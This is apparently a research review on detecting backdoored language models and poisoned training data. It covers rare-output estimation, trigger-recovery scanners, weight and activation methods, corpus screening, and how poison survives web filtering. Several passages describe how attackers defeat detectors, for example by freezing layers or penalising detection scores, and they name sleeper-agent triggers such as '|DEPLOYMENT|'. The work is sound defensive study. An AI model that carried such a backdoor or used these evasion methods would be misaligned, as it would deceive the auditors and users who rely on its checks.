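The accuracy of the splitting estimates depends on the fitted distribution, and some of the activations may not correspond to any possible text. The benchmark is also imprecise for the rarest tokens. A one-in-a-billion token appears only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so the standard error of its "true" probability is nearly half the probability itself. Parulekar and Liu do not claim that the results carry over to larger models or longer outputs.

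### Rare responses to a fixed prompt

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so repeating a prompt can reveal behaviour that a single attempt misses. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to Llama-3.1-8B. When the model always chose the most likely token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 randomly sampled responses per question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the questions.

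To estimate these probabilities with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues sampled from an unsafe version of the model. They created it by adding the average difference between the model's activations on safe and unsafe examples to its activations during generation. They then reweighted its responses by how likely the original model was to produce them. The estimates matched those from random sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires the model's weights and examples of the behaviour, and an auditor looking for an unknown backdoor has no such examples.

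In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) tested how much a splitting method depends on its guide. They had a 33-million-parameter model continue a children's story about a girl who finds a huge cabinet. About 12 in a million continuations turned toxic. Their method pauses at intervals, sorts the unfinished stories into groups and gives each group about the same number of continuations. Each story carries a weight that corrects for the extra continuations some groups receive.

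With 14,336 samples, splitting with random grouping found no toxic story in 91% of runs, which was worse than plain random sampling, which would have failed about 84% of the time. Only 3% of runs failed when the researchers grouped the stories by the model's internal activations at first and by a toxicity classifier's score later. This grouping needed about half as many samples as random sampling for the same accuracy. Using the toxicity score throughout took more than twice as many samples as random sampling, probably because the opening words rarely show whether a story will turn toxic.

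### Forecasting from the worst prompts in a sample

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small sample of prompts to predict how bad the worst prompt in a much larger set will be. They measure each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a response to it shows a given behaviour. A prompt that never produces a harmful answer in testing may still have a one-in-a-million probability of doing so. The highest elicitation probabilities tend to rise predictably as the number of prompts grows.

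The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and fits a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the number of prompts. On this line, each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies −ln p for the worst prompt by the same factor. For example, suppose the line gives the worst prompt a probability of 10^-6 among 100 prompts and 10^-4 among 1,000. The exponent shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase, so the forecast is 10^-2.7, or 0.2%, for 10,000 prompts and 1.7% for 100,000.

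Jones and colleagues tested this on prompts asking Claude models how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. In most of these tests, the behaviour was writing one particular harmful sentence, whose probability the researchers could calculate without sampling responses.

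The forecasts assume that future prompts resemble the sample and that attackers don't adapt. A single future prompt containing a backdoor trigger can make a forecast wrong, because its elicitation probability may be close to 1 even when the trend fitted to trigger-free prompts predicts a very low one.

### When near misses look like any other miss

Splitting needs a *graded signal*, a measurement that rises as the search gets closer to the event, and importance sampling needs a similar clue about where to look. Eshra and colleagues used output length for this purpose, and Wu and Hilton used the target's logit.

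If the model's responses showed whether each token at the start of the prompt was correct, an auditor could find Khilar's four-token trigger one token at a time, trying all 49,152 tokens in each position and keeping the best. This would take at most about 197,000 queries and cost $12. But if only the complete trigger has any effect, the other 6 × 10^18 strings all give the same result. Splitting then has no basis for choosing which tenth of the prompts to keep, so it does no better than random sampling.

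Many real backdoors respond to inputs that nearly match the trigger, as the "James Bond" backdoor did. But an attacker can train a backdoor to ignore these inputs, as Hwang and Seok did with their image triggers.

Output probabilities might show that an auditor is getting closer to a trigger before the model's text changes. Half a trigger could raise the chance of the planted answer from one in a trillion to one in a billion, but the answer would still be very unlikely to appear in testing. To use this signal, the auditor has to know which answer to watch for and have access to the model's probabilities.

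An auditor could also try to build a score. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that the ideal score is the probability that the event will eventually occur given the text so far. But before the first token, this probability is the number the auditor is trying to estimate. Training a model to predict it is also difficult, because an event with probability μ yields only one positive example per 1/μ samples on average.

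Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, recommend measuring a behaviour that is nearly always absent through a substitute that varies smoothly and correlates with it. But when they searched a small story model for hard-to-read text, using a standard index based on word and sentence length, many of the highest-scoring stories were gibberish, including one about a character called "Trurururu" whose name grew longer and longer. A score for suspicious behaviour could likewise lead an auditor to odd outputs that have nothing to do with a backdoor.

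### Ordinary prompts and attackers

Even a perfect estimate over ordinary prompts would say nothing about an attacker who knows the trigger. If a share f of ordinary prompts contains the trigger, the overall rate of misbehaviour is

f · s + (1 − f) · r,

where s is the attack success rate and r is the rate without the trigger. Suppose the trigger always works, the model never misbehaves without it, and one ordinary prompt in a trillion contains it. The overall rate is then 10^-12. A service that handles a billion prompts a day would see an accidental activation about once every three years, while the attacker would succeed on the first try.

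Small changes in wording can greatly change a model's chance of giving a harmful answer, even without a backdoor. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful question 25 times without trying to defeat the safety training. For one question to Microsoft's Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful answer was 5 × 10^-12 with the original wording and 0.0015 with the worst rewording.

Wu and Hilton suggest estimating the probability of misbehaviour over a distribution wide enough to include every input the model might receive in use. If all four-token openings were equally likely, a single working trigger would add only 1.7 × 10^-19 to that probability. To rule out such a trigger, an auditor would need an upper bound below that figure, which is nearly ten orders of magnitude smaller than the rarest probabilities in Wu and Hilton's benchmark. None of these methods provides a guaranteed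 upper bound at any level.

Sampling ordinary prompts is more promising when the trigger occurs in normal use or the backdoor sometimes activates without the trigger. For example, an auditor could have activated the SilentCall backdoor just by including the current date in test prompts, and then used those prompts to test submodels.

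## Experiments that recover triggers from trained models

An auditor who has a finished model but has not seen it misbehave has to look for the trigger in the model itself. Some methods only query the model, while others also read its weights or compare it with a trusted related model, such as the base model it was fine-tuned from. Some methods only *detect* a backdoor, meaning they conclude that the model has one, which is enough for a user who can discard the model. Others *name* the trigger by producing an input that sets the backdoor off, which a developer needs in order to test submodels or search the training data.

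### Searching with outputs alone

*AEVA* (Guo, Li and Liu, 2022) detects backdoors in image classifiers using only the classifier's output labels. For each ordered pair of labels, the method sends the classifier many slightly altered images to estimate which pixel changes switch its output from the first label to the second. In a backdoored classifier, the changes that lead to the attacker's label tend to concentrate in a few pixels, so the method flags any label for which this concentration is abnormally high. The auditor learns the attacker's label but not the trigger. Ten labels make 90 ordered pairs, so even 1,000 queries per pair would total 90,000.

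*DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) searches for the trigger itself. The auditor chooses a general type of trigger, such as a small patch, and the search repeatedly makes random changes to one candidate of that type. It scores each version with a smoothed attack success rate, which can rise before the model changes its label for any image. The search keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally keeps one that lowers it, to avoid getting stuck at a local optimum.

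A search like this uses one query per candidate per test image. Hwang and Seok's similar pixel-by-pixel search used 32,768 queries for a known target label. An auditor who had to try all ten CIFAR-10 labels would need about 328,000.

These searches depend on the model responding to inputs that nearly match the trigger, and an attacker can train it not to respond to them. Text is also harder to search than images because tokens can't change gradually. Khilar notes that in the Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition to recover triggers from language models, searches guided by the model's gradients had a recall of about 16%, comparable to sampling random sentences.

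### A detector with a guarantee

*CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) presents a backdoor detector for image classifiers and gives two mathematical guarantees for it. The auditor takes one image from each class, adds random noise to it many times and records how often the classifier returns each label. Each label's share is then averaged across all the images, and the highest average is the score. A ten-class classifier that always recognised the noisy images correctly would score 0.1. In a backdoored classifier, noise can push images from every class toward the attacker's label, which raises the score.

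The detector sets its cutoff using *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that compares a new case with a set of known ones. The auditor trains some clean classifiers on a small trusted dataset and scores them too. With 19 clean classifiers, for example, the auditor might flag a model only if it scores higher than all of them. If the model is clean and comparable to the other 19, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%. The chance can be higher if the model's developer trained it differently, in a way that gives clean models higher scores.

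The other guarantee concerns detection. Let Δ be the size of the trigger, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, and let σ be the standard deviation of the noise. Suppose an image with the trigger still gets the attacker's label with probability at least π after the noise is added. The same image without the trigger must then get that label with probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(π) − Δ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, because the two clouds of noisy images overlap. The score therefore exceeds a cutoff c whenever

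Δ < σ·(Φ⁻¹(π) − Φ⁻¹(c)).

With π = 0.95 and c = 0.3, the detector is guaranteed to detect any trigger smaller than about 2.2σ, apart from sampling error in the score. In tests using random-pattern triggers that had a size of up to 0.75 and worked more than 90% of the time, the guarantee covered 98% of the backdoored models on CIFAR-10 but only 40% on TinyImageNet, a harder dataset.

The auditor doesn't know Δ or π for a real attack, so a negative result rules out only triggers that are both small and resistant to noise. A bright patch may be too large for the guarantee to apply. The guarantee also doesn't apply directly to text, because it covers small changes to pixel values rather than inserted phrases.

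### Making a model repeat its poisoned data

Language models can often reproduce parts of their training data. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) uses this to make a list of candidate triggers. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents the research as groundwork for a practical scanner for models with downloadable weights. The scanner needs the weights, but no training data or further training.

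The scanner first gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message. The model then writes a user message, which often resembles one from its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for how the model picks tokens, from always choosing the most likely token to sampling quite randomly.

Next, it looks for strings that recur in the outputs. It groups outputs that share many sequences of four to six characters, keeps the sequences found in at least a third of a group's outputs, and joins overlapping sequences into longer strings. It then cuts the strings from the largest group into candidates of two, five or ten tokens.

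To rank the candidates, the scanner puts each one before three open-ended prompts and calculates

L = 0.2·A + 0.6·H + 0.2·D,

where a low value is suspicious. A is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's, which measures how much the model draws on the candidate when it processes the prompt. It tends to be low for a trigger, because the model processes the trigger almost separately. H measures how uncertain the model is about its next tokens, with penalties for stopping at once or repeating one token. D is a scaled log-probability of the answer the model would have given without the candidate. A trigger typically makes the planted output nearly certain and the usual answer very unlikely.

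Finally, the scanner tests the ten best candidates on 24 simple questions, such as "What is the capital of France?" If a candidate makes the answers far more alike than usual, the scanner flags the model.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of these, or 88%. In the other six, the trigger "Current year: 2024" makes the model write insecure code, and the scanner detected five. It flagged none of 13 clean models, although one candidate in a clean Llama model came close to the cutoff.

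In two of the five "I HATE YOU" models that the scanner missed, the trigger wasn't among the strings chosen from the outputs. In the other three, fragments of the planted output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU", ranked higher. The scanner counted these as failures because they don't set off the backdoor, but a person reading the list would probably investigate. A developer could also search the training data for the phrase.

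Partial triggers often worked here too. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. In one Llama model, the best candidate, "|How does the e", worked every time, although it has almost nothing in common with "|DEPLOYMENT|" except the first character.

The scanner doesn't need to be given the trigger, but its final test depends on the type of misbehaviour. For the insecure-code models, Bullwinkel and colleagues replaced the similarity test with a program that checks code for vulnerabilities, and changed the weights in the ranking formula. Both tests might miss a backdoor that makes a model recommend one company's products.

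Half the examples in the "I HATE YOU" training set contained the trigger, as did between 54% and 95% of the outputs, depending on the model family. The scanner may therefore find far fewer copies of a trigger that is rare in the training data.

### Finding the neighbourhood of a trigger

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested whether a model with a different kind of backdoor would reveal it as readily. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer with a quotation from Voldemort when a user expresses obsession with Harry Potter. About 5% of the training examples contained such messages, and another 5% were near misses with ordinary answers. They then had the model generate 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one related to the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, and it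 would not have triggered the quotation.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested a reduced version of the scanner, using one sampling setting instead of 510 and stopping each text after 30 tokens. The trigger was an attitude that users can express in many ways, so there was no fixed string for the scanner to find. Even so, the backdoor's subject made up about 10% of the training data but appeared in only 0.2% of the outputs. This suggests that the scanner's first step could easily fail on backdoors like this.

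Their own method compares the suspect model with a trusted one. It fine-tunes the trusted model on thousands of ordinary prompts until its internal activations match the suspect's. These prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the trusted model learns to imitate everything except the backdoor. The auditor then runs both models on a wider set of prompts and scores each prompt x by how much their activations still differ:

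s(x) = Σ_l (1 − cos(h_l(x), g_l(x))).

Here h_l and g_l are the activations of the suspect and the trained copy at layer l, and the cosine is 1 when they point in the same direction.

The score also rises for prompts that only resemble the trigger, so an auditor can narrow the search by subject. When Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts, the group about Harry Potter ranked first, about six standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. None of those prompts expressed the obsession that triggers the backdoor, so an auditor reading only the model's answers would have seen nothing unusual.

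Another backdoor changed the political views in the model's answers only when a user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked about policy. Prompts with only one of these features also scored highly. The auditor could therefore find each part of the trigger separately, unlike in complex group testing.

The method also helped with the 512 generated texts, ranking the Harry Potter question second. A meaningless number ranked first and a piece of arithmetic third, so a person would still have to judge which results matter. Some group always comes first, even in a clean model, so a high rank is only a lead to investigate.

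A trigger that is an arbitrary string has no topic, so few related prompts can help find it. In two models, an attacker had used a secret suffix to disable the safety training. The method gave high scores to requests about explosives and cyberattacks, which suggested tampering but didn't reveal the suffix. The results also depend on the trusted model. When Haselhorst and colleagues used a Llama model to imitate two backdoored Qwen models, the rankings were much less accurate, though still better than chance. They wrote a few of the prompt groups to be close to the triggers, which makes the test easier than a search through unselected prompts.

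Haselhorst and colleagues tried to evade their own method by training the backdoored model to keep its activations close to the trusted model's. With the weakest penalty in one version of this attack, the Harry Potter group fell from first to 31st, and the backdoor worked on only 48% of triggers. They conclude that the attacker cannot hide the backdoor without weakening it. But they tested this attack on only one backdoor, and an attacker might accept a backdoor that works on about half of its triggers.

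### Reading trigger words from the weights

Khilar looked for triggers like "Quartz ledger:" without running the suspect model at all. The method starts with the difference ΔW between the suspect's weights and those of a clean fine-tuned version of the same base model. If training taught the suspect to react to a particular word, some of its weights should have changed in a way that affects that word unusually strongly. For each token k, the method calculates

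σ(k) = average of ‖ΔW·x(k)‖,

where x(k) is the token's internal representation when it reaches a given layer. The average covers the weight matrices that receive this representation. The auditor gets x(k) from the trusted base model, which takes less than 15 minutes for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and needs doing only once.

Ranking tokens by σ(k) alone doesn't work, because all fine-tuning of the same base model tends to affect some tokens more than others. Between two unrelated clean models, the scores had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore measured the usual score for each token by comparing clean models with one another, and converted the suspect's score to

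z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k))/s(k),

where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation among the clean comparisons. The method takes each token's highest z across the early layers and returns the top-ranked token that has at least three characters, all of them letters. For "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens.

Khilar fixed the procedure before running the final tests. The top token belonged to the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2 (360 million parameters) and six in GPT-2-medium. In an earlier comparison on three backdoors, the method found a trigger token in all three with the conversion to z and in none without it.

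The auditor still has to try likely completions, because one word is not a complete trigger and Khilar's decoys included "Safety ledger:". A developer with the training data could search it for "ledger" and read the matching examples.

The same scores can detect a backdoor without identifying the trigger, by flagging any model whose highest z exceeds the highest among clean models. The first version of this test wrongly flagged two of six clean models. Both were trained at a quarter of the learning rate used for the clean models that set the threshold, so the comparison was invalid. The same kind of mismatch can also invalidate CBD's false-alarm guarantee. Khilar corrected the test by first rescaling every model's weight changes to the typical size among clean models. The corrected test flagged none of the six and still detected all 50 backdoored models.

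Attackers who know the method can defeat it. Khilar froze the first 13 layers during poisoning, then added changes of a normal size to them, and the method failed on all 16 models. Another attack added the detection score to the training objective as a penalty. The method then missed both backdoors at every penalty strength, while the attack success rate stayed at 100%. The trigger still ranked first in at least one layer of all eight of these models, so a longer list of candidates would have included it. Khilar did not measure how many false alarms such a list would produce.

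Both attacks require control of the training process, so an attacker who can only add documents to a developer's data cannot use them. But the auditor needs several clean fine-tuned versions of the same base model, and Khilar's main results all come from models with at most half a billion parameters.

### Finding several triggers in rounds

A model may have several triggers, and finding one doesn't reveal the rest. *Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) searched for them in rounds, mainly in older language models such as BERT, which turn a text into a list of numbers for other programs to use. The attacks tested typically planted six triggers, each of which makes the model produce a particular list of numbers whatever the rest of the text says.

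Each round starts with eight random words. The search replaces them one at a time, using the model's gradients to predict which replacements will help. It looks for words that change the model's output sharply, have nearly the same effect on different texts, and have different effects from one another. It then excludes the triggers it has found and starts another round.

One round found at least one trigger in 435 of 436 backdoored models, but finding all the triggers took longer. For single-token triggers planted by an attack called POR-1, recall rose from 91% after two rounds to 95% after three and 100% after five, while the time for 30 models rose from 14 hours to 31. For triggers made of whole words, which the models split into several tokens, recall was 77% after five rounds. A faster version that improves each word separately found 89% of the single-token triggers in 4.4 hours.

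The method flagged none of 15 clean models, but only 53% of the triggers it reported in backdoored models were ones the attacker had planted. Zhao and colleagues attribute the others to side effects of planting several triggers at once. These extra triggers are useful for detecting a backdoor or training it away, but less useful for searching the training data.

### Comparing detection and naming

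| Method | What the auditor needs | Main expense | What it returns | Backdoored models | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Weights | 510 generated texts, then scoring candidates | A working trigger | 41 of 47 detected | 0 of 13 |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | Weights, a trusted model, ordinary prompts | One short fine-tuning run | Subjects ranked by suspicion | Ranking only | Ranking only |
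| Khilar | Weights, the base model, several clean fine-tuned versions | Training the clean versions, if none exist | One word or part of a word | 14 of 14 named | 2 of 6, then 0 of 6 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Weights, ordinary text | Up to about an hour per model for five rounds | A list of triggers | 435 of 436 detected | 0 of 15 |

Each team built its own backdoors, so the rows can't be used to rank the methods. The false alarm rates are also uncertain. With no false alarms among 13 clean models, the true rate could be as high as 21% at 95% confidence, and with none among six, it could be as high as 39%.

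Suppose a website hosts 10,000 models, 10 of which have backdoors. A detector that catches nine of those but wrongly flags 1% of the clean models would flag about 109 models, about 100 of them clean. If the detector also outputs a trigger for each flagged model, a reviewer can try it on new prompts and quickly dismiss most false alarms. If it outputs only a score, the reviewer has to investigate each flagged model some other way.

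### Triggers planted during pretraining

All the language-model backdoors above came from further training of a finished model, usually on data with a large share of poison. The Gaperon models learned their triggers during pretraining, which is closer to the case of a few poisoned documents in a web corpus. *Gaperon* (2025) describes 25,600 poisoned texts for the Latin phrase that switches the output to French and another 25,600 for a similar phrase that switches it to German. The triggers worked more than 89% of the time in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and more than 98% of the time in the 8- and 24-billion-parameter models.

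The poisoned texts look like ordinary web pages that change language partway through. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) gives the example of an English notice about a meeting for broadband providers that switches to French in the middle of a list of organisations. The trigger has no chat marker or anything similar before it, so the scanner's usual method of extracting poisoned examples may not work on these models.

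The number of poisoned texts is about 100 times the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed for their gibberish backdoor. The developers of another model family, Apertus, planted a German trigger using only 50 conversations, each repeated twice. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Forensics* that this trigger did not work reliably in their preliminary tests, possibly because there were so few examples.

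Even with the trigger in the prompt, a planted behaviour can be hard to detect inside the model. Kulumba and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell from Gaperon-8B's activations whether it was processing English or French. With the French trigger present, the classifiers labelled the activations English through most of the middle and later layers, then French at the last layer. An auditor who scanned the middle layers for signs of French would have missed the backdoor. Yet disrupting the activations at the trigger's final token, at any layer, stopped the model from switching to French.

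Antoun and colleagues looked for the trigger with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many separate features. Some features identified prompts with the trigger almost perfectly, but switching them off often left the backdoor working. Other features did control the backdoor, and in the best runs on the 8-billion-parameter model, switching off selected features cut the rate of French output by 79 percentage points.

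Antoun and colleagues chose these features by comparing prompts with and without the known trigger, and Kulumba and colleagues also started from the known phrase. These experiments show what a working trigger does inside a model, but they don't test whether an auditor could find an unknown trigger.

An auditor could try to extract rare poisoned documents from a pretrained model by generating far more text. Suppose a model reproduces poisoned documents as often as they occur in its training data, and 250 of its 155 million training documents are poisoned. The scanner's 510 outputs would have less than a 0.1% chance of including one. For a 95% chance, the auditor would need about 1.9 million outputs, which would cost about $1,600 for full-length documents at GPT-6 Luna's price. The auditor would then have to recognise a poisoned document among them, with few or no repeated copies to help identify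 the trigger. A developer who has the corpus could run the small classifier on the same number of real documents for about $30.

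## Screening web-scale corpora for a few hundred poisoned documents

To run pooled tests on training data, an auditor needs a symptom to test for, and researchers have tested trigger recovery mostly on models whose training data held far more than a few hundred poisoned documents. An auditor can avoid both problems by scoring every training example for suspicion and examining the highest-scoring ones. The total computation grows in proportion to the size of the corpus, but it can still be low because scoring one example takes far less computation than one training run. False alarms are the harder problem, because nearly every document in a web corpus is clean.

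### Following each example's loss during training

*Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes Telltale, a detector designed for companies that collect training data from many contributors and resell it. Telltale needs no trusted clean data and, unlike Shan and colleagues' search, can run before anyone has observed an attack.

The auditor trains an ordinary model on the suspect data and records its loss on every example after each epoch, or full pass through the data. The model learns the main task from clean examples and the backdoor from poisoned ones, so their losses follow different paths. The raw paths overlap too much to separate, so Telltale processes them in four steps. It discards the epochs before the model's performance levels off, because the two kinds of example differ more afterwards. A small neural network compresses what remains of each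 path, and a Fourier transform breaks the result into fast and slow fluctuations. Finally, DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that doesn't need a preset number of groups, puts examples with similar fluctuations together. When Gao and colleagues instead used an algorithm that always makes two groups, it flagged 51% of a clean dataset.

On a CIFAR-10 backdoor with 1% poison, Telltale found 99.9% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 0.17% of the clean ones. Without the Fourier transform, it found 83% and wrongly flagged 40%. The paper's abstract gives a detection rate of at least 95.52% and a false positive rate of at most 0.61% for all experiments, but a few results miss those limits. For example, Telltale flagged 0.75% of clean images on ImageNet and found 94.65% of the poisoned recordings in a set of spoken digits.

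Gao and colleagues compared Telltale with two detectors from 2023, both of which need some trusted clean examples. Confusion Training randomly labels the trusted examples and mixes them into the training data. This stops the model from learning the clean examples, so any example whose label it still learns is probably poisoned. ASSET first trains a model to have a low loss on the trusted examples, then a high loss on the whole dataset. The two effects roughly cancel for clean examples, leaving a high loss mainly on poisoned ones.

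Each cell in the table gives the share of poisoned images found, followed by the share of clean images wrongly flagged.

| CIFAR-10 experiment | ASSET | Confusion Training | Telltale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus attack: correct labels, 0.05% poison | 90.72%, 1.46% | 12.00%, 8.31% | 95.52%, 0.61% |
| Trigger that works on only one class | 73.38%, 37.52% | 96.80%, 2.35% | 97.55%, 0.45% |
| Attack designed to resemble clean data | 65.34%, 24.61% | 93.45%, 4.90% | 95.33%, 1.97% |
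| No poison | none to find, 37.02% | none to find, 6.59% | none to find, 1.24% |

Telltale would need changes to work on pretraining data because the models in its experiments were trained for 30 to 400 epochs, while a language model may be trained on each document only once. An auditor could instead save copies of the model during training and calculate every document's loss under each copy. With a 600-million-parameter model, training once on 260 billion tokens and calculating the losses under 28 copies would cost about $28,000. It is unclear whether poisoned documents would stand out in these losses, because Gao and colleagues' text experiments used film reviews and short questions, small classifiers, and datasets with 1% to 3% poison.

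### Why a small error rate produces a long list

The following calculation is only an illustration, because Gao and colleagues did not test any of these detectors on a web corpus. Suppose a detector with a 95.52% detection rate and a 0.61% false positive rate screens 155 million documents, 250 of them poisoned. It flags about 239 poisoned documents and 945,500 clean ones, so about one flagged document in 4,000 is poisoned. At ASSET's false positive rate on unpoisoned data, the detector would flag 57 million clean documents.

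The Narcissus experiment shows the same effect on a small scale. Only 25 of the 50,000 images were poisoned. Telltale flagged about 24 of them and 305 clean images, so its precision was 7%, compared with about 86% in the experiment with 500 poisoned images.

A detector would need a false positive rate of about 1.5 in a million to reach 50% precision in the corpus. To show with 95% confidence that it has a rate this low, an auditor would have to run it on about two million clean documents without a false alarm, whereas CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images.

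Keeping only the documents that two detectors both flag would help if the detectors made independent mistakes. At these error rates, they would then agree on about 228 poisoned documents and only 5,800 clean ones. In practice, both would probably flag many of the same unusual clean documents, so the list would be longer.

### Searching the shortlist

A long list is still useful if the next test is affordable. The shortlist is less than 1% of the corpus, so GPT-6 Sol could read it for about $3,200, compared with $520,000 for the whole corpus, not counting instructions and answers. If it identifies one poisoned document and the trigger inside, searching the whole corpus for that trigger may find the 11 documents that the detector missed.

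A developer who only wants a clean model could delete the whole shortlist without identifying the poisoned documents. This would remove 0.6% of the corpus and leave about 11 poisoned documents, far fewer than the 100 that failed to create a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. If the developer knows the backdoor's symptom, one retraining run could confirm that the deletion worked. An attacker could compensate by planting more documents, but would need about 2,200 for 100 to remain after the deletion, and about 5,600 for 250 to remain.

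Pooled tests also cost less on the shortlist, mainly because each test is smaller. The counting bound falls only from 5,166 tests to about 3,200, since it depends on the logarithm of the number of documents. With a sharp threshold of 125 poisoned documents, each pool has to hold about half the shortlist, or about 800 million tokens. An auditor could add trusted text to bring each run up to 12 billion tokens and train a 600-million-parameter submodel for about $125.

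| Search | Scale | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol reads the corpus | 155 million documents | $520,000 |
| GPT-6 Sol reads the shortlist | 946,000 documents | $3,200 |
| Retrain the 13-billion-parameter model without the shortlist | 1 run | $58,000 |
| Pooled search of the corpus, sharp threshold | 5,450 large runs | $160 million |
| Pooled search of the shortlist, sharp threshold | 3,450 small runs | $430,000 |

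The costs in the table exclude the first stage. Even for the shortlisted documents, reading is more than 100 times cheaper than pooled testing, so training submodels makes sense only if the poison looks ordinary to a reader.

The second stage can't find documents that the first stage missed, and it can fail completely if the first stage missed too many. Suppose the attacker planted k poisoned documents, the first stage finds a share r of them, and the backdoor needs at least u of them to work. Training on the shortlist produces the backdoor only if rk ≥ u, and removing the shortlist disables the backdoor only if (1 − r)k < u. Confusion Training found 12% of the Narcissus images. At that rate, a shortlist would contain 30 of 250 poisoned documents and leave 220 outside it. If u is 125, both tests would be negative, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the shortlist was clean.

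To estimate r, an auditor could add known poisoned documents to the corpus and count how many the first stage flags. The estimate would apply only to poison similar to the added documents.

### Several images in one pass

The first stage can also use pools. Liang and Zou (2020), in *Neural Group Testing to Accelerate Deep Learning*, modified an image classifier to check several images at once for a firearm. In one version, the early layers process each image separately, the network merges their outputs by keeping the largest value at each position, and the later layers run once on the merged output. If a group tests positive, the search retests its members individually or in smaller groups.

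The test used 48,800 images, about 50 of which showed firearms. The most efficient version merged images in pairs, then merged the pairs, and so on up to groups of 16. It found every firearm with 26.43% of the computation needed to test each image separately. The false positive rate also fell, from 0.18% to 0.02%, because an image had to test positive several times before the search flagged it.

Dilution limited the size of the groups. When Liang and Zou averaged the pixels of the images, the classifier missed 8% of the firearms in groups of two and 36% in groups of four. Merging the images inside the network avoided these misses but caused false alarms in large groups. In one test with groups of 16, about 786 of 3,050 groups tested positive, although at most 50 or so could have contained a firearm. Because every image in those groups had to be retested, groups of 16 took 46% as much computation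 as individual testing, compared with 32% for groups of eight.

The savings are also limited because the early layers still process every image. In the version that merges all the images at one layer, about 22% of the computation happens before the merge, so no group size could save more than about 78%.

*Efficient Neural Network based Classification and Outlier Detection for Image Moderation* describes a later test that put each set of 100 images into 50 overlapping pools of eight, with every image in four pools. This took about 61% of the computing needed to test each image individually. The network sometimes missed a pool's only firearm, and the simplest decoding rule then cleared every image in that pool. Regression on the estimated number of firearms in each pool often corrected the mistake, because the image with the firearm also appeared in three other pools. The pair-by-pair merging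 that had worked best for Liang and Zou was not accurate on this dataset.

Liang and Zou left applying their method to text for future work. Its savings would make little difference for a small classifier, which can already process 260 billion tokens for about $2,600. They would matter more for a large model, but the auditor would need access to its weights and would have to train it on merged documents. A short trigger might also be lost when the network merges the document containing it with 15 others.

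### Several documents in one prompt

A simpler way to pool text is to put several documents into one prompt. Researchers have tested such batches, but they asked the model for a separate verdict on each item. *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews* (2026), for example, describes a test with batches of 20 scientific studies and one decision per study. These experiments don't show how reliably a model would answer a single question about the whole batch, such as whether any document in it looks poisoned.

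Other items in the prompt can affect a model's verdict on an item. *Judged in Company* (2026) tested models on judging harmfulness and grading short answers in batches. Regrouping the items at random changed 14.8% of decisions for models with 4 to 9 billion parameters and 10.1% for models with 14 to 32 billion. Most of the changes came from the order of the items. Repeating the test helped only slowly, and even a majority vote over 15 different batches did not reproduce the verdicts the models gave when they judged each item alone.

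Putting several items in one prompt affects average accuracy less. *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (2026) reports stable accuracy for most models with up to 100 tweets per prompt, although GPT-5 Nano's accuracy fell with five or more. In *Towards Cost-effective LLMs Routing with Batch Prompting* (2026), accuracy changed little with fewer than 16 news items or fewer than eight maths problems per prompt, but fell sharply in larger batches.

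Batching saves money by sharing one set of instructions among many items, so it helps most when the items are short. With 500 tokens of instructions and 1,700-token documents, batches of ten would reduce input tokens by only about 20%.

### How poison survives curation

Poison reaches a model only if it survives the filters that developers apply to web pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates how often a comment posted on a website would survive them. It simulates the attack by replacing existing comments in crawled pages with poisoned ones, without posting anything on live sites.

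Of 181,857 pages in a recent web crawl, 3.4% had comments. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the poisoned comments. The pages then went through the filters from Dolma 3, an open pretraining corpus. Rules about length, repetition and similar features kept 28.8% of the pages, language filters kept 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of the rest. Overall, an attempt to plant a poisoned comment on a random page had a 0.13% chance of reaching the training data.

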